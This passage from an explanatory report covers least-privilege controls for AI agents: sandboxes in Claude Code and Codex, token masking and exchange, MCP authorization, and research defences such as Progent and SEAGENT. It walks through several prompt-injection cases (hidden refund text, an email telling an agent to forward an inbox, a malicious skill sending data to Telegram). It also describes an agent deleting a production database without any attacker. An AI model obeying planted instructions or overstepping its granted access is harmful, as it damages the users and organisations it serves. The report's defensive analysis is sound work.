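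The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private network system not connected to the real one. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks connections to anything except Claude Code's proxy. The list of allowed hosts starts empty, so it does not include the package registry when npm tries to connect through the proxy. In the ordinary manual mode, the command waits while Claude Code prompts the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. If the package's setup script then tries to send a key to another server, Claude Code prompts the developer again. The developer can also choose a stricter setting that makes the proxy refuse every unlisted host without prompting.

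The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so hiding a key file from shell commands does not hide it from the file-reading tool. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or in a version of the sandbox that can wrap any program.

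### Using a key without reading it

If the shop keeps its own packages in a private registry, npm needs a token to download them. Claude Code can "mask" this token by giving the command a placeholder, which npm puts in its request. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. The package's setup script can use the registry, but it never receives the token, so it can't send it to anyone to use later.

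The developer has to set this up, because Claude Code doesn't protect credentials of this kind by default. The developer should also name the hosts that may receive each token. Otherwise the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed host, and any untrustworthy host among them could collect it.

The cloud version of Claude Code handles Git in a similar way. Code in the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks what the code is trying to do, including whether it is changing the right branch (line of work), before attaching the real token. Codex's cloud version deletes secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that can use secrets and the network to install software, followed by an agent phase without the secrets. This is safer, but it doesn't help if the agent needs to log in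 to something halfway through its task.

Masking prevents code from stealing a key but not from misusing it. Masking alone would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the sandbox had allowed connections to Railway, the proxy would have inserted the real token into the deletion request. Blocking connections to Railway would have stopped the request.

### Default settings and approval prompts

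Codex's sandbox is on by default and Claude Code's is off, but the two are otherwise fairly similar. The table compares them on a developer's own machine, using OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026 and Anthropic's as of October. The entries for Claude Code assume the developer has turned the sandbox on and let sandboxed commands run without approval.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
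| Commands can read | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Commands can write to | Project folder, a temporary folder and folders the developer adds | Project folder, temporary folders and folders the developer adds |
| Network | Approved hosts only, through a proxy | None |
| Asks the developer before | Connecting to a new host, or running a command outside the sandbox | Writing outside those folders, or running a command that needs the network |

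Codex recommends these settings for folders under version control, where a developer can undo a bad change, and read-only access for other folders. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, while Codex can also use the sandbox that Wiesen describes. Some coding agents have no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that opencode relied on permission rules without any confinement by the operating system.

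A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission, since a command that can do little harm doesn't need a person's approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its staff's use of Claude Code, though it did not explain how it measured this. Fewer prompts may also improve security, because people who have to approve many commands stop reading them.

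*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. A second AI model reviewed the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted someone. It approved 713 and rejected 7. After the rejections, Codex found another way forward in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

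The sandbox enforces fixed limits, but the reviewing model can make mistakes. In tests on artificial cases, the model caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught only 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped without any attacker, for example by deleting something irreversibly. The PocketOS deletion also involved an agent overstepping without an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people can mislead the model and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

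### How many flaws confinement has contained

Browsers face a similar problem to agents, because they run code from whatever site a person visits. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, splits its work between a "browser kernel", which deals with the operating system, and a rendering engine, which processes web pages inside a sandbox. Barth and colleagues sorted recent browser flaws by where each would have fallen in this design. About 70% of the most serious flaws, which let an attacker run any code, were in the rendering engine.

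Barth and colleagues cautioned that the number of flaws is not an ideal measure of security. Chromium's 2008 sandbox also protected mainly the user's files, so an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still act as the user on any website. An agent's sandbox can likewise protect the disk while the agent misuses a service it is allowed to use.

The evidence on agents is weaker. Several of the 11 real attacks on agents that Christodorescu and colleagues analysed violated least privilege, including one that leaked secrets from Devin, a coding agent. But they chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show what share of attacks a good sandbox would stop. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that a prototype blocked all 20 attempts to run destructive commands. All 20 were on the prototype's own list of forbidden commands, so the test provides little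 evidence about commands that nobody thought to list. The OpenSSH result is more persuasive because the split protected against flaws that its designers didn't know about.

### What confinement costs

Sandboxes often break software. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code lists many examples. Docker, the most common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect even to an allowed host, because they ignore the proxy. On a Mac, some cloud providers' tools fail to verify secure connections. A developer can exempt a command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the developer's full access. If it runs a file in the project folder, the agent can edit that file to run any code outside the sandbox.

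A sandbox can also stop a script halfway. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that limits enforced only while code runs can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If a script moves the shop's receipts to a new folder and the sandbox then blocks it from updating the index, the index still points to the old folder and nobody can find the receipts.

The slowdown depends on the design. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 seconds without it, a 39% increase, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%. Most of the delay came from copying the project so that the prototype could undo a failed command, which ordinary sandboxes don't do. In Airlock, the two virtual machines reduced file-system performance by less than 15% and network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the lower bandwidth to have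 little effect on typical agent tasks.

Inconvenience is probably a bigger problem than speed, because it leads people to do without the sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents said they currently ran them in a sandbox. Another 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one. The 33 current and former users complained most about network connections, setting up their tools again and sharing files. Most of those who had never used a sandbox had not considered it. This was an informal survey of Prasakis's contacts and fellow students, a third of whom worked in security, so use among developers in general may well be lower. But 26 respondents used Codex, and some may have been running its default sandbox without realising it.

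OpenAI has seen its own staff weaken the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to "Full Access", which removes the limits, or write rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which in effect allows any Python program. One user's rule always let Codex start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

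A company can take some of these choices away from its staff. At OpenAI (2026), administrators require Codex to run in a sandboxed mode, and users can't override this. They also list the hosts that Codex may contact without approval. Anthropic lets administrators require Claude Code's sandbox too, but by default Claude Code still runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start, for example because some software is missing. To prevent this, administrators must change a second setting so that Claude Code exits instead, but then it won't run on Windows outside the Linux subsystem.

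## What should an agent's identity and credentials allow?

A sandbox can limit the refund agent's code to connecting only to the billing service, but it doesn't control which refunds that service allows. The billing service has to decide that from the request and its credentials, which might identify an employee, a service account or both.

### Three ways to log in

Suppose an employee called Kim asks the agent to refund the cracked kettle in ticket 5120. Kim may refund up to $500, and the agent up to $100.

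In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses Kim's login. Kim might give it a password or run it on a computer where Kim is already logged in. The billing service would treat the agent's request as Kim's and allow a $500 refund. The log would list the refund as Kim's, and nobody could later prove whether Kim or the agent made it. To lock out the agent, the shop would have to change Kim's password, which would interrupt Kim's work too.

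*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that giving agents personal and work credentials "has quickly become a common pattern". This practice reduces accountability, which matters most in fields such as finance and healthcare, where people may need to prove who made a transaction. Some agents can ask the user for more information partway through a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to request a password.

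In the second arrangement, several programs share a service account. Suppose the refund agent, the nightly billing job and a stock-control program all use an account called "shop-tools". The account must have every permission that any of the three needs, so the refund agent can also change stock records. The log records that shop-tools made a refund, but not which program sent the request or which employee wanted it. If the shop replaces the account's password, all three programs stop until someone updates them. In July 2026, Microsoft warned that secrets shared between agents "erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete".

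The shop's refund-agent account is better than this because only one agent uses it. The log identifies the agent, and the shop can disable it without stopping anything else. But the token still doesn't identify Kim. A trainee with no permission to make refunds could ask the agent for one, and the billing service would allow it because refund-agent has permission. The agent would then be a confused deputy even if the ticket contained no hidden instructions.

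In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and also presents proof that it is acting for Kim.

| | Kim's login | Shared service account | Own identity, acting for Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billing service receives | Kim's name | The name shop-tools | Both names, Kim and refund-agent |
| It can apply | Kim's limit | The account's limit | Kim's limit and the agent's |
| The log shows | Kim made a refund | shop-tools made a refund | refund-agent made a refund for Kim |
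| To stop the agent, the shop can | Change Kim's password, which interrupts Kim | Replace the account's password, which stops other programs | Disable refund-agent, or end its right to act for Kim |

Microsoft recommends that logs record the agent, the person it acted for, its role and scope, the resource, the action and the time. They should also include a reference number that links the agent's request to the resulting actions in other systems. Without a clear rule about whose authority an agent uses, investigators with complete logs may still be unable to tell who authorized an action.

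A company can impose the third arrangement only on agents it runs. If a customer gives a personal shopping agent the password to the shop's website, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that standards bodies are in the early stages of work on credentials for such agents.

### What an agent may do for a particular person

When an agent acts for someone, the billing service should allow a refund only if it falls within four limits: what the person may do, what the agent may do, what the task needs and what the organisation permits. Let U, A, T and O be the sets of refunds that these four limits allow. The agent's effective authority is their intersection, which contains only the refunds that appear in all four sets:

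E = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ O

Kim may refund any customer up to $500, and the agent may refund any customer up to $100. Ticket 5120 names customer 4711, so the task requires refunds only to that customer. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds above $1,000. The agent may then refund customer 4711 up to $100 and may not refund anyone else.

If a trainee who may refund only $20 makes the same request, the agent's limit falls to $20. If the trainee can't make refunds at all, the agent can't either. The task allows payments only to customer 4711, so the intersection also excludes the extra $90 for a second customer that was requested in hidden text in ticket 5120.

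This works only if the customer number doesn't come from the model, because hidden text could mislead the model. The ticket service could look up the customer when Kim opens the ticket and supply the number itself.

The intersection also covers only one request at a time, so customer 4711 could receive $100 ten times unless the billing service keeps a total for each ticket. A similar problem arises when an agent combines information. Kim and the agent might both have permission to read each of two files that together reveal something Kim should not know. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

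AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* explains where companies can set these limits on Amazon's platform. Broad limits go on the role the agent's program runs under, and limits for a single operation go on temporary credentials for that operation. The service that holds the data takes the user's identity from the token and checks that user's permissions. So even if an agent's role gives it access to a system, the agent can't do anything there that its user couldn't. This is much stricter than giving an agent all of its operator's permissions, which the Financial Times's sources said AWS did with its own AI tools.

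### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for someone with limited permissions and without the person's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension, also known as RFC 8693, for trading one token for another. The shop could use it as follows:

1. Kim logs in to the support application. The authorization server, which issues the shop's tokens, gives the application a token that identifies Kim.
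2. Kim opens ticket 5120 and asks for a refund. The agent's program sends the authorization server Kim's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It asks for a new token that it can use to make refunds at the billing service.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether refund-agent may act for Kim. Kim's token can contain a field called "may_act", which identifies a program with that right.
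4. The authorization server issues the new token, which lasts for one minute.
5. The agent's program sends the new token to the billing service with the refund request. The billing service validates the token and then checks the customer and the amount.

The authorization server should also authenticate the program that asks for the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for other tokens.

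The new token has five fields that matter here, and each can prevent a different kind of misuse if the billing service checks it.

| Field | Value | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Kim | An employee using the agent to exceed their own refund limit |
| Actor | refund-agent | The agent's refunds appearing in the log as Kim's own |
| Audience | The billing service | Someone using the token at the file store |
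| Scope | Make refunds | Someone using the token to change a customer's bank details |
| Expiry | One minute after issue | Someone using a copy of the token from an old log |

A scope is a short piece of text whose meaning each service defines. A "refunds" scope doesn't limit the token to $100 or to customer 4711. NIST points to another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program ask for more detailed permissions. The shop could use it to put the customer and the maximum amount in the token. Otherwise, the billing service has to get these limits elsewhere, such as from the ticket service.

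Requesting one token for several services can also give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose the agent needs to read tickets and write refunds, so its program asks for a token with the scopes "read" and "write" for the ticket service and the billing service. The request covers every combination of scope and service, so if the authorization server grants it, the agent can also change tickets and read billing records. Two separate tokens, one to read tickets and one to write refunds, would avoid this.

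### Naming the agent does not limit it

The actor field shows that refund-agent is acting for Kim, but it doesn't reduce what the agent may do. If the billing service checks only Kim's permissions, it will let the agent refund $500. The $100 limit applies only if the authorization server writes it into the token or the billing service has a separate rule for refund-agent.

The standard doesn't require either. A program that asks for an exchange must supply a subject token, but it may leave out the actor token, the audience and the scope. Software can therefore follow the standard and still issue a token with all of Kim's permissions. If the program leaves out the actor token, Jones and colleagues call the result impersonation. The billing service then can't tell the agent from Kim, just as with a borrowed password, although the token may still have a narrow scope and expire soon.

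Limits can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the refund agent hands the job to a payments agent that may send up to $1,000. The authorization server can issue a token that lists the payments agent as the current actor and the refund agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, the billing service must base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. It would check Kim's $500 limit and the payments agent's $1,000 limit, and allow up to $500. To keep the refund agent's $100 limit, the authorization server would have to include it in the new token. NIST mentions a proposed format called Transaction Tokens that is meant to preserve limits in this way.

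Different systems may also record the same delegation differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent the actor across several common kinds of token, or to show what type of entity the actor is. A billing service that applies a special limit to AI agents might therefore not recognise an agent in a token from another company. McGuinness proposes a common format, but it is an individual's draft and not yet a standard.

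### Credentials that expire

Developers often give an agent a key that works for months because this is the quickest way to get the agent running. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and NIST notes that such keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. PocketOS's over-broad token was similarly stored in an unrelated file. If programs request credentials only when they need them, and the credentials soon expire, a thief who finds an old copy can't use it. AWS recommends that agents' credentials last 15 to 60 minutes.

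Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's identity the same across tasks, giving it few permissions by default and adding others only while a task needs them. For example, a supervisor might approve a higher refund limit for five minutes so that the agent can issue a $150 refund.

Expiry also limits how long a token keeps working after a company withdraws access. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling Kim's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens that the agent obtained with it. Suppose the shop disables Kim's account at noon, and the agent obtained a one-minute token 30 seconds earlier. A billing service that relies on the token alone would accept it for another 30 seconds, or for nearly an hour if it were a one-hour token.

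A short token lifetime does much less to restrain the agent itself. If the billing service can process five refunds a second and has no daily cap, an agent with a one-minute token valid for any customer could make 300 refunds of $100, or $30,000 in total. With a 15-minute token, it could make 4,500 refunds, or $450,000. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, well within the lifetime of even a one-minute token.

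An agent that has followed a malicious instruction can request a new token when the old one expires. Unless the authorization server refuses, the agent can continue for as long as its program runs. A cap on daily refunds or a single-use token would limit the damage from a misled agent as well as from someone who steals its token.

### Proving identity without a stored password

An agent that requests a new token every minute must prove each time that it is the refund agent. If it uses a password stored in a file, anyone who steals the password can request tokens too.

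SPIFFE is a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and Booth and colleagues suggest it as one way to identify agents. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, runs a component on each machine to identify the programs there. When the refund program requests its identity, the component checks with the operating system which program is calling and which user it runs as. On Kubernetes, it can also check the program's service account. If these details match an entry an administrator registered for refund-agent, the component supplies a short-lived certificate or token, so the refund program never needs a password.

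How much this proves depends on what the administrator registered. If the entry specifies only the user, any script the agent runs as that user can obtain the same identity. The shop could prevent this by running scripts as a separate user, as some sandboxes do. Even an exact match doesn't show whether the model has just read a malicious ticket.

A thief may still copy a token after the program receives it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties each token to a private key that the program keeps. The program must use the key to sign a proof for every request, so a thief can't use the token without the key. NIST expects this to help in many cases of token theft. It doesn't help against prompt injection, because the program would sign a malicious request like any other.

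### Limits that no role can exceed

Permissions tend to change over time, and one careless change could give an agent far too much access. AWS recommends two kinds of upper limit to guard against this. One is a permission boundary, which applies to a single role. If someone later gives that role broader permissions, any that fall outside the boundary have no effect. AWS recommends a boundary for every agent's role, partly because an agent that can edit access policies could otherwise increase its own permissions.

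A service control policy applies across an organisation's accounts. The shop could use one to prevent its agents from deleting backups, whatever their individual roles allow. These limits correspond to O in the formula and don't grant any permissions. They work only if agents can't edit them.

AWS also suggests limiting when and where a role's permissions apply. For example, a role might work only from the company's own network, so a thief elsewhere couldn't use its credentials. These controls cover operations on Amazon's platform, such as deleting a disk. They can't enforce a $100 limit inside the shop's own billing service, so the shop would have to write that rule itself.

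### What the standards require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. Its current access rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), date from July. In them, "must" marks what software has to do to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from. Authorization as a whole is optional, so a developer can build an MCP server that accepts requests from anyone and still follow the standard.

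For servers that do support authorization over the web, the strictest rules concern the audience, which is the server a token is meant for. A program must state which server it wants a token for. The server must check that the token is meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. If the refund agent connects to the ticket service through MCP, the ticket service can't forward the agent's token to the billing service. It needs a separate token to call the billing service, which it could get by token exchange. Without these rules, an attacker who took over the ticket service might be able to use agents' tokens to make refunds.

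The July revision also covers connections to several authorization servers. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that an agent may connect across several systems and organisations. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) changes, a program must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. An authorization server should identify itself in its replies, so that the program can detect a reply from the wrong server. The protocol's developers expect to make this compulsory in a later version.

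MCP recommends least privilege but doesn't require it. Programs should request only the scopes they need, and a server that refuses a request should list the scopes needed for it. The program should then ask for a new token with those scopes and the ones it already had. This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but it also lets an agent's permissions grow during a session. If the refund agent reads a receipt, saves a note and then deletes a temporary file, it may end up with a token that allows all three. Microsoft recommends the safer approach of ending extra permissions automatically when the task ends.

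MCP's rules are looser for programs that run on the same machine and communicate directly, without a network connection. These programs should take their credentials from their environment, such as the variables they receive at startup, instead of following MCP's authorization process. A developer who runs an agent and its tools on one laptop may therefore have none of the audience checks described above.

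### What companies and NIST advise

Microsoft and AWS recommend, but do not require, narrow permissions and temporary access for agents. Microsoft also recommends giving each agent its own identity, a written purpose, and a named person responsible for approvals and incidents. Companies should practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials before an emergency. Each service that receives a request should check the agent's permissions, even if the software that coordinates the agent has already done so. AWS rates the risk of not following its recommendations as high. Neither company reports how many incidents these practices prevent.

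NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper consists mainly of questions, including how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. NIST plans to focus first on agents inside companies and address agents from untrusted outside sources later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in the series that began with *Back to the Future*.

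The project should eventually produce a practice guide, with an example system that NIST builds from commercial products. In November, it was still at the planning stage. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis and lists a draft project description as a future step. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

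NIST's guidance on tokens is further along. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a draft for government agencies and cloud providers, and NIST (2026) announced the final version in September. The draft contains "implementation recommendations", according to its subtitle, so this too is advice. Companies can already use the OAuth and SPIFFE standards to give their agents proper identities, but they must decide for themselves how to combine the two.

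## How can the smallest sufficient set of permissions be found?

A token can limit the refund agent to the permissions a task needs only if someone has worked out which ones those are. Administrators usually start with an account's standing permissions, which it holds all the time, and try to remove the unnecessary ones. To find these, they can study the account's past activity or the code of the program that uses the account.

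### Permissions from usage logs

Cloud platforms log the permissions that each account uses. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer shows administrators when a user last used each policy and can write a new policy from the user's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends checking the tool regularly, but warns that the new policy may be too strict.

Suppose the shop gives refund-agent only the permissions it used in September and October. In January, customers return Christmas presents, and the agent needs the folder of gift receipts for the first time. The file store denies access, which is a nuisance, but staff will notice and an administrator can add the permission.

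A policy built from logs can also be too broad, which is harder to notice. If a hidden instruction in a ticket once made the agent open the payroll folder, the log includes that access and the new policy will allow it. Logs from a longer period include more of the rare but legitimate actions, but also more of any past misuse.

### Permissions from program code

The alternative is to work out which permissions a program needs from its source code, before anyone runs it. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) presents PrivLess, a tool that does this for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. PrivLess finds each call a function makes to a cloud service and looks up the permission the call requires. Any permission that the developer granted but the code does not require is excess.

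Finding out which permissions a call needs is difficult because AWS's documentation is scattered and often incomplete. PrivLess combines six sources of evidence, including naming conventions and the official list of permissions, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Some calls require an extra permission only when the programmer uses a certain option, so PrivLess adds that permission only if the option appears in the code.

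Code analysis tends to overestimate what a program needs. It normally counts calls in functions that nothing uses any more, and if a file's name comes from a customer's ticket, it may have to count every file as one the program could open. It can also miss a call that the program builds only while running.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta applied PrivLess to 789 open-source applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. This average is misleading because only 47.7% of the applications had any excess. Most of the excess came from wildcards, which grant many permissions at once. The rule "s3:*" allows all 106 actions in AWS's main storage service, and a single asterisk allows every action in every service.

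Across the study, the ratio of excess was also much higher where all of an application's functions shared a policy (95.94) than where each function had its own (3.60). In one application, five functions used the same database table and shared the same six permissions, although each needed only one. An attacker who took over the function for listing tasks could have deleted tasks.

Of the applications, 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that an attacker could use to gain more permissions. The applications were public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, so companies' own systems may be better or worse. Still, the results show that developers often grant far too many permissions, even when the program's needs are written in its code.

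### Why an agent needs permissions for each task

Neither method works well for the refund agent, which chooses its actions at run time. Code analysis would list every tool, and a usage log would list everything that any past ticket required. A set of permissions that covers every ticket would give the agent more access than it needs for any single ticket.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email agent. The agent needs permission to send email if the user wants to send Alice an update, but not if the user wants a summary of unread messages. If it had that permission while summarizing, an instruction hidden in one of the messages could make it send the inbox to a stranger.

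Least privilege applies to more than the choice of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things to limit: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what arguments the tool receives, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. For ticket 5120, the arguments should be customer 4711 and $40. The model may need only the date and total from the receipt, and a sub-agent that converts currencies needs no access to refunds.

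There may also be no single smallest set. A set of permissions is minimal for a task if removing any one of them makes the task impossible. Suppose the refund agent can confirm a purchase by reading either the customer's order history or the folder of all receipts from that day. Each permission is a minimal set on its own, and neither includes the other. The order history exposes everything one customer has bought, while the folder exposes one day's purchases by many customers.

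*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how an earlier system, MiniScope, handles this problem. MiniScope first uses the fact that some OAuth scopes include others, so it can prefer "read this calendar" to "manage all calendars". Where neither option includes the other, it assigns each a penalty and uses integer programming, a method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total penalty. Setting the penalties requires judgment, since the shop would have to decide whether exposing one customer's history is worse than exposing many customers' receipts.

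### How Progent sets permissions for one task

Progent checks every tool call against a policy that changes as the agent works. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids a tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else.

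In the main example, a user tells an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. The policy allows only one action, a search for emails from Alice with that subject.
2. The agent finds the email, which says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes new rules for reading emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages. This would expand the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
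3. The agent looks up the account and learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes a rule that Slack messages may go only to alice. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model that writes the policy, it may propose a rule that allows sending email. That would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
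5. The agent tries to forward the inbox, but no rule allows it and Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack as the user wanted.

Progent needs to reliably distinguish narrowing a policy from expanding it. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Changing P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion, even if it removes ten rules and adds only one new recipient.

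An argument can be any piece of text, so Progent can't compare the two sets call by call. It translates the policies into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is no such call, the change is a narrowing.

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement". It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the policy, because the solver doesn't read the attacker's text.

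*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a stricter design for coding agents. It sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model reads any files or tool results, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that ceiling. A stranger's text can't influence the ceiling, but such a system could complete Alice's tasks only if the ceiling happened to include Slack from the start.

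### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return. ASB (Agent Security Bench) has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. Both measure how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes (utility).

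Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks. A simpler defence that removes whole tools before the task starts did worse on AgentDojo. Because it ignores a tool's arguments, it must either block a tool the task needs or leave that tool fully open to the attacker.

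Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of them.

The results depend on what happens to proposed expansions. Shi and colleagues compared four settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Treatment of changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays in force throughout | 2.5% |
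| Deny all | Narrowings apply and expansions fail | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Approve all | Every change applies | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The main results come from the "approve all" setting, which represents a careless user. This makes the low attack rates more impressive, but it also means that the solver stopped nothing in those tests. The improvement came from the policies, which a model wrote, usually well. Approving every change let the agent complete more tasks than keeping the first policy did, and it was also safer, probably because many of the changes narrowed the policy.

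The human reviewer's perfect score depends on assuming a reviewer who has strong security awareness, never lets an agent send money to unrestricted recipients, and always rejects a malicious address. A tired employee might allow both.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval, but this doesn't measure how many tasks would need a user's approval. The tests also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which probably reduced the number of expansions. In the shop, a similar rule could let the refund agent read many files unrelated to its ticket.

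Progent helped models that were already harder to fool. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. When Shi and colleagues connected it to several common agent frameworks, about 1% of attacks succeeded. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent, but then it can't check built-in tools that bypass the proxy, which violates the old requirement of complete mediation. Developers can avoid this problem by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

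### SEAGENT and the source of information

Progent's rules cover the tool and its arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAGENT, a system that also takes account of where the information behind a call came from.

SEAGENT builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether its output is personal. Agents and databases have simpler labels. Each policy pairs a path through the graph with a decision to allow the action, deny it or ask the user.

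One of the test policies denies any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows from untrusted outside information. Another stops an untrusted agent from using sensitive tools, even through other agents. In one example, a user installs a third-party web search agent whose hidden instructions make it tell a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy, but SEAGENT detects the path from the search agent to the lock and denies the action.

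Attacks succeeded in 39.14% of AgentDojo cases without any defence and in none with SEAGENT. No attacks succeeded with SEAGENT on InjecAgent, another benchmark, either. These results assume correct labels. A language model assigned the labels, and people then checked and corrected them.

Under the rule against untrusted information, SEAGENT would deny every refund that the agent tried to make after reading a ticket, because customers write the tickets and the shop should therefore label them as untrusted. The shop could change "deny" to "ask", but then staff would have to approve each refund. The rule would probably also block Progent's own example, because the instruction to post on Slack comes from an email.

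Ji and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks with a different benchmark, API-Bank, so the number of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks that the same rules would block is unknown. On API-Bank, SEAGENT wrongly stopped none of the tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more. Agents with SEAGENT made slightly more correct tool calls than unprotected agents on tasks with one tool or at least three. On two-tool tasks, the share of correct calls fell from 79.27% to 71.34%, and from 74.39% to 50.00% in a second version of the test that used SEAGENT's memory system. Half is a poor score for tasks that need only two tools, although Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss in the second version as modest.

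SEAGENT's 0% and Progent's 1.0% don't show that SEAGENT is better, because the two teams used different rules, labels and measures of ordinary performance. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that proposals of this kind are hard to compare without a shared formal basis. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

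### SkillScope and the actions of agent skills

An agent's excess permissions can also come from instructions that its user installs. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular job. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work" that records how long a user concentrates and draws a graph. The skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer and command history.

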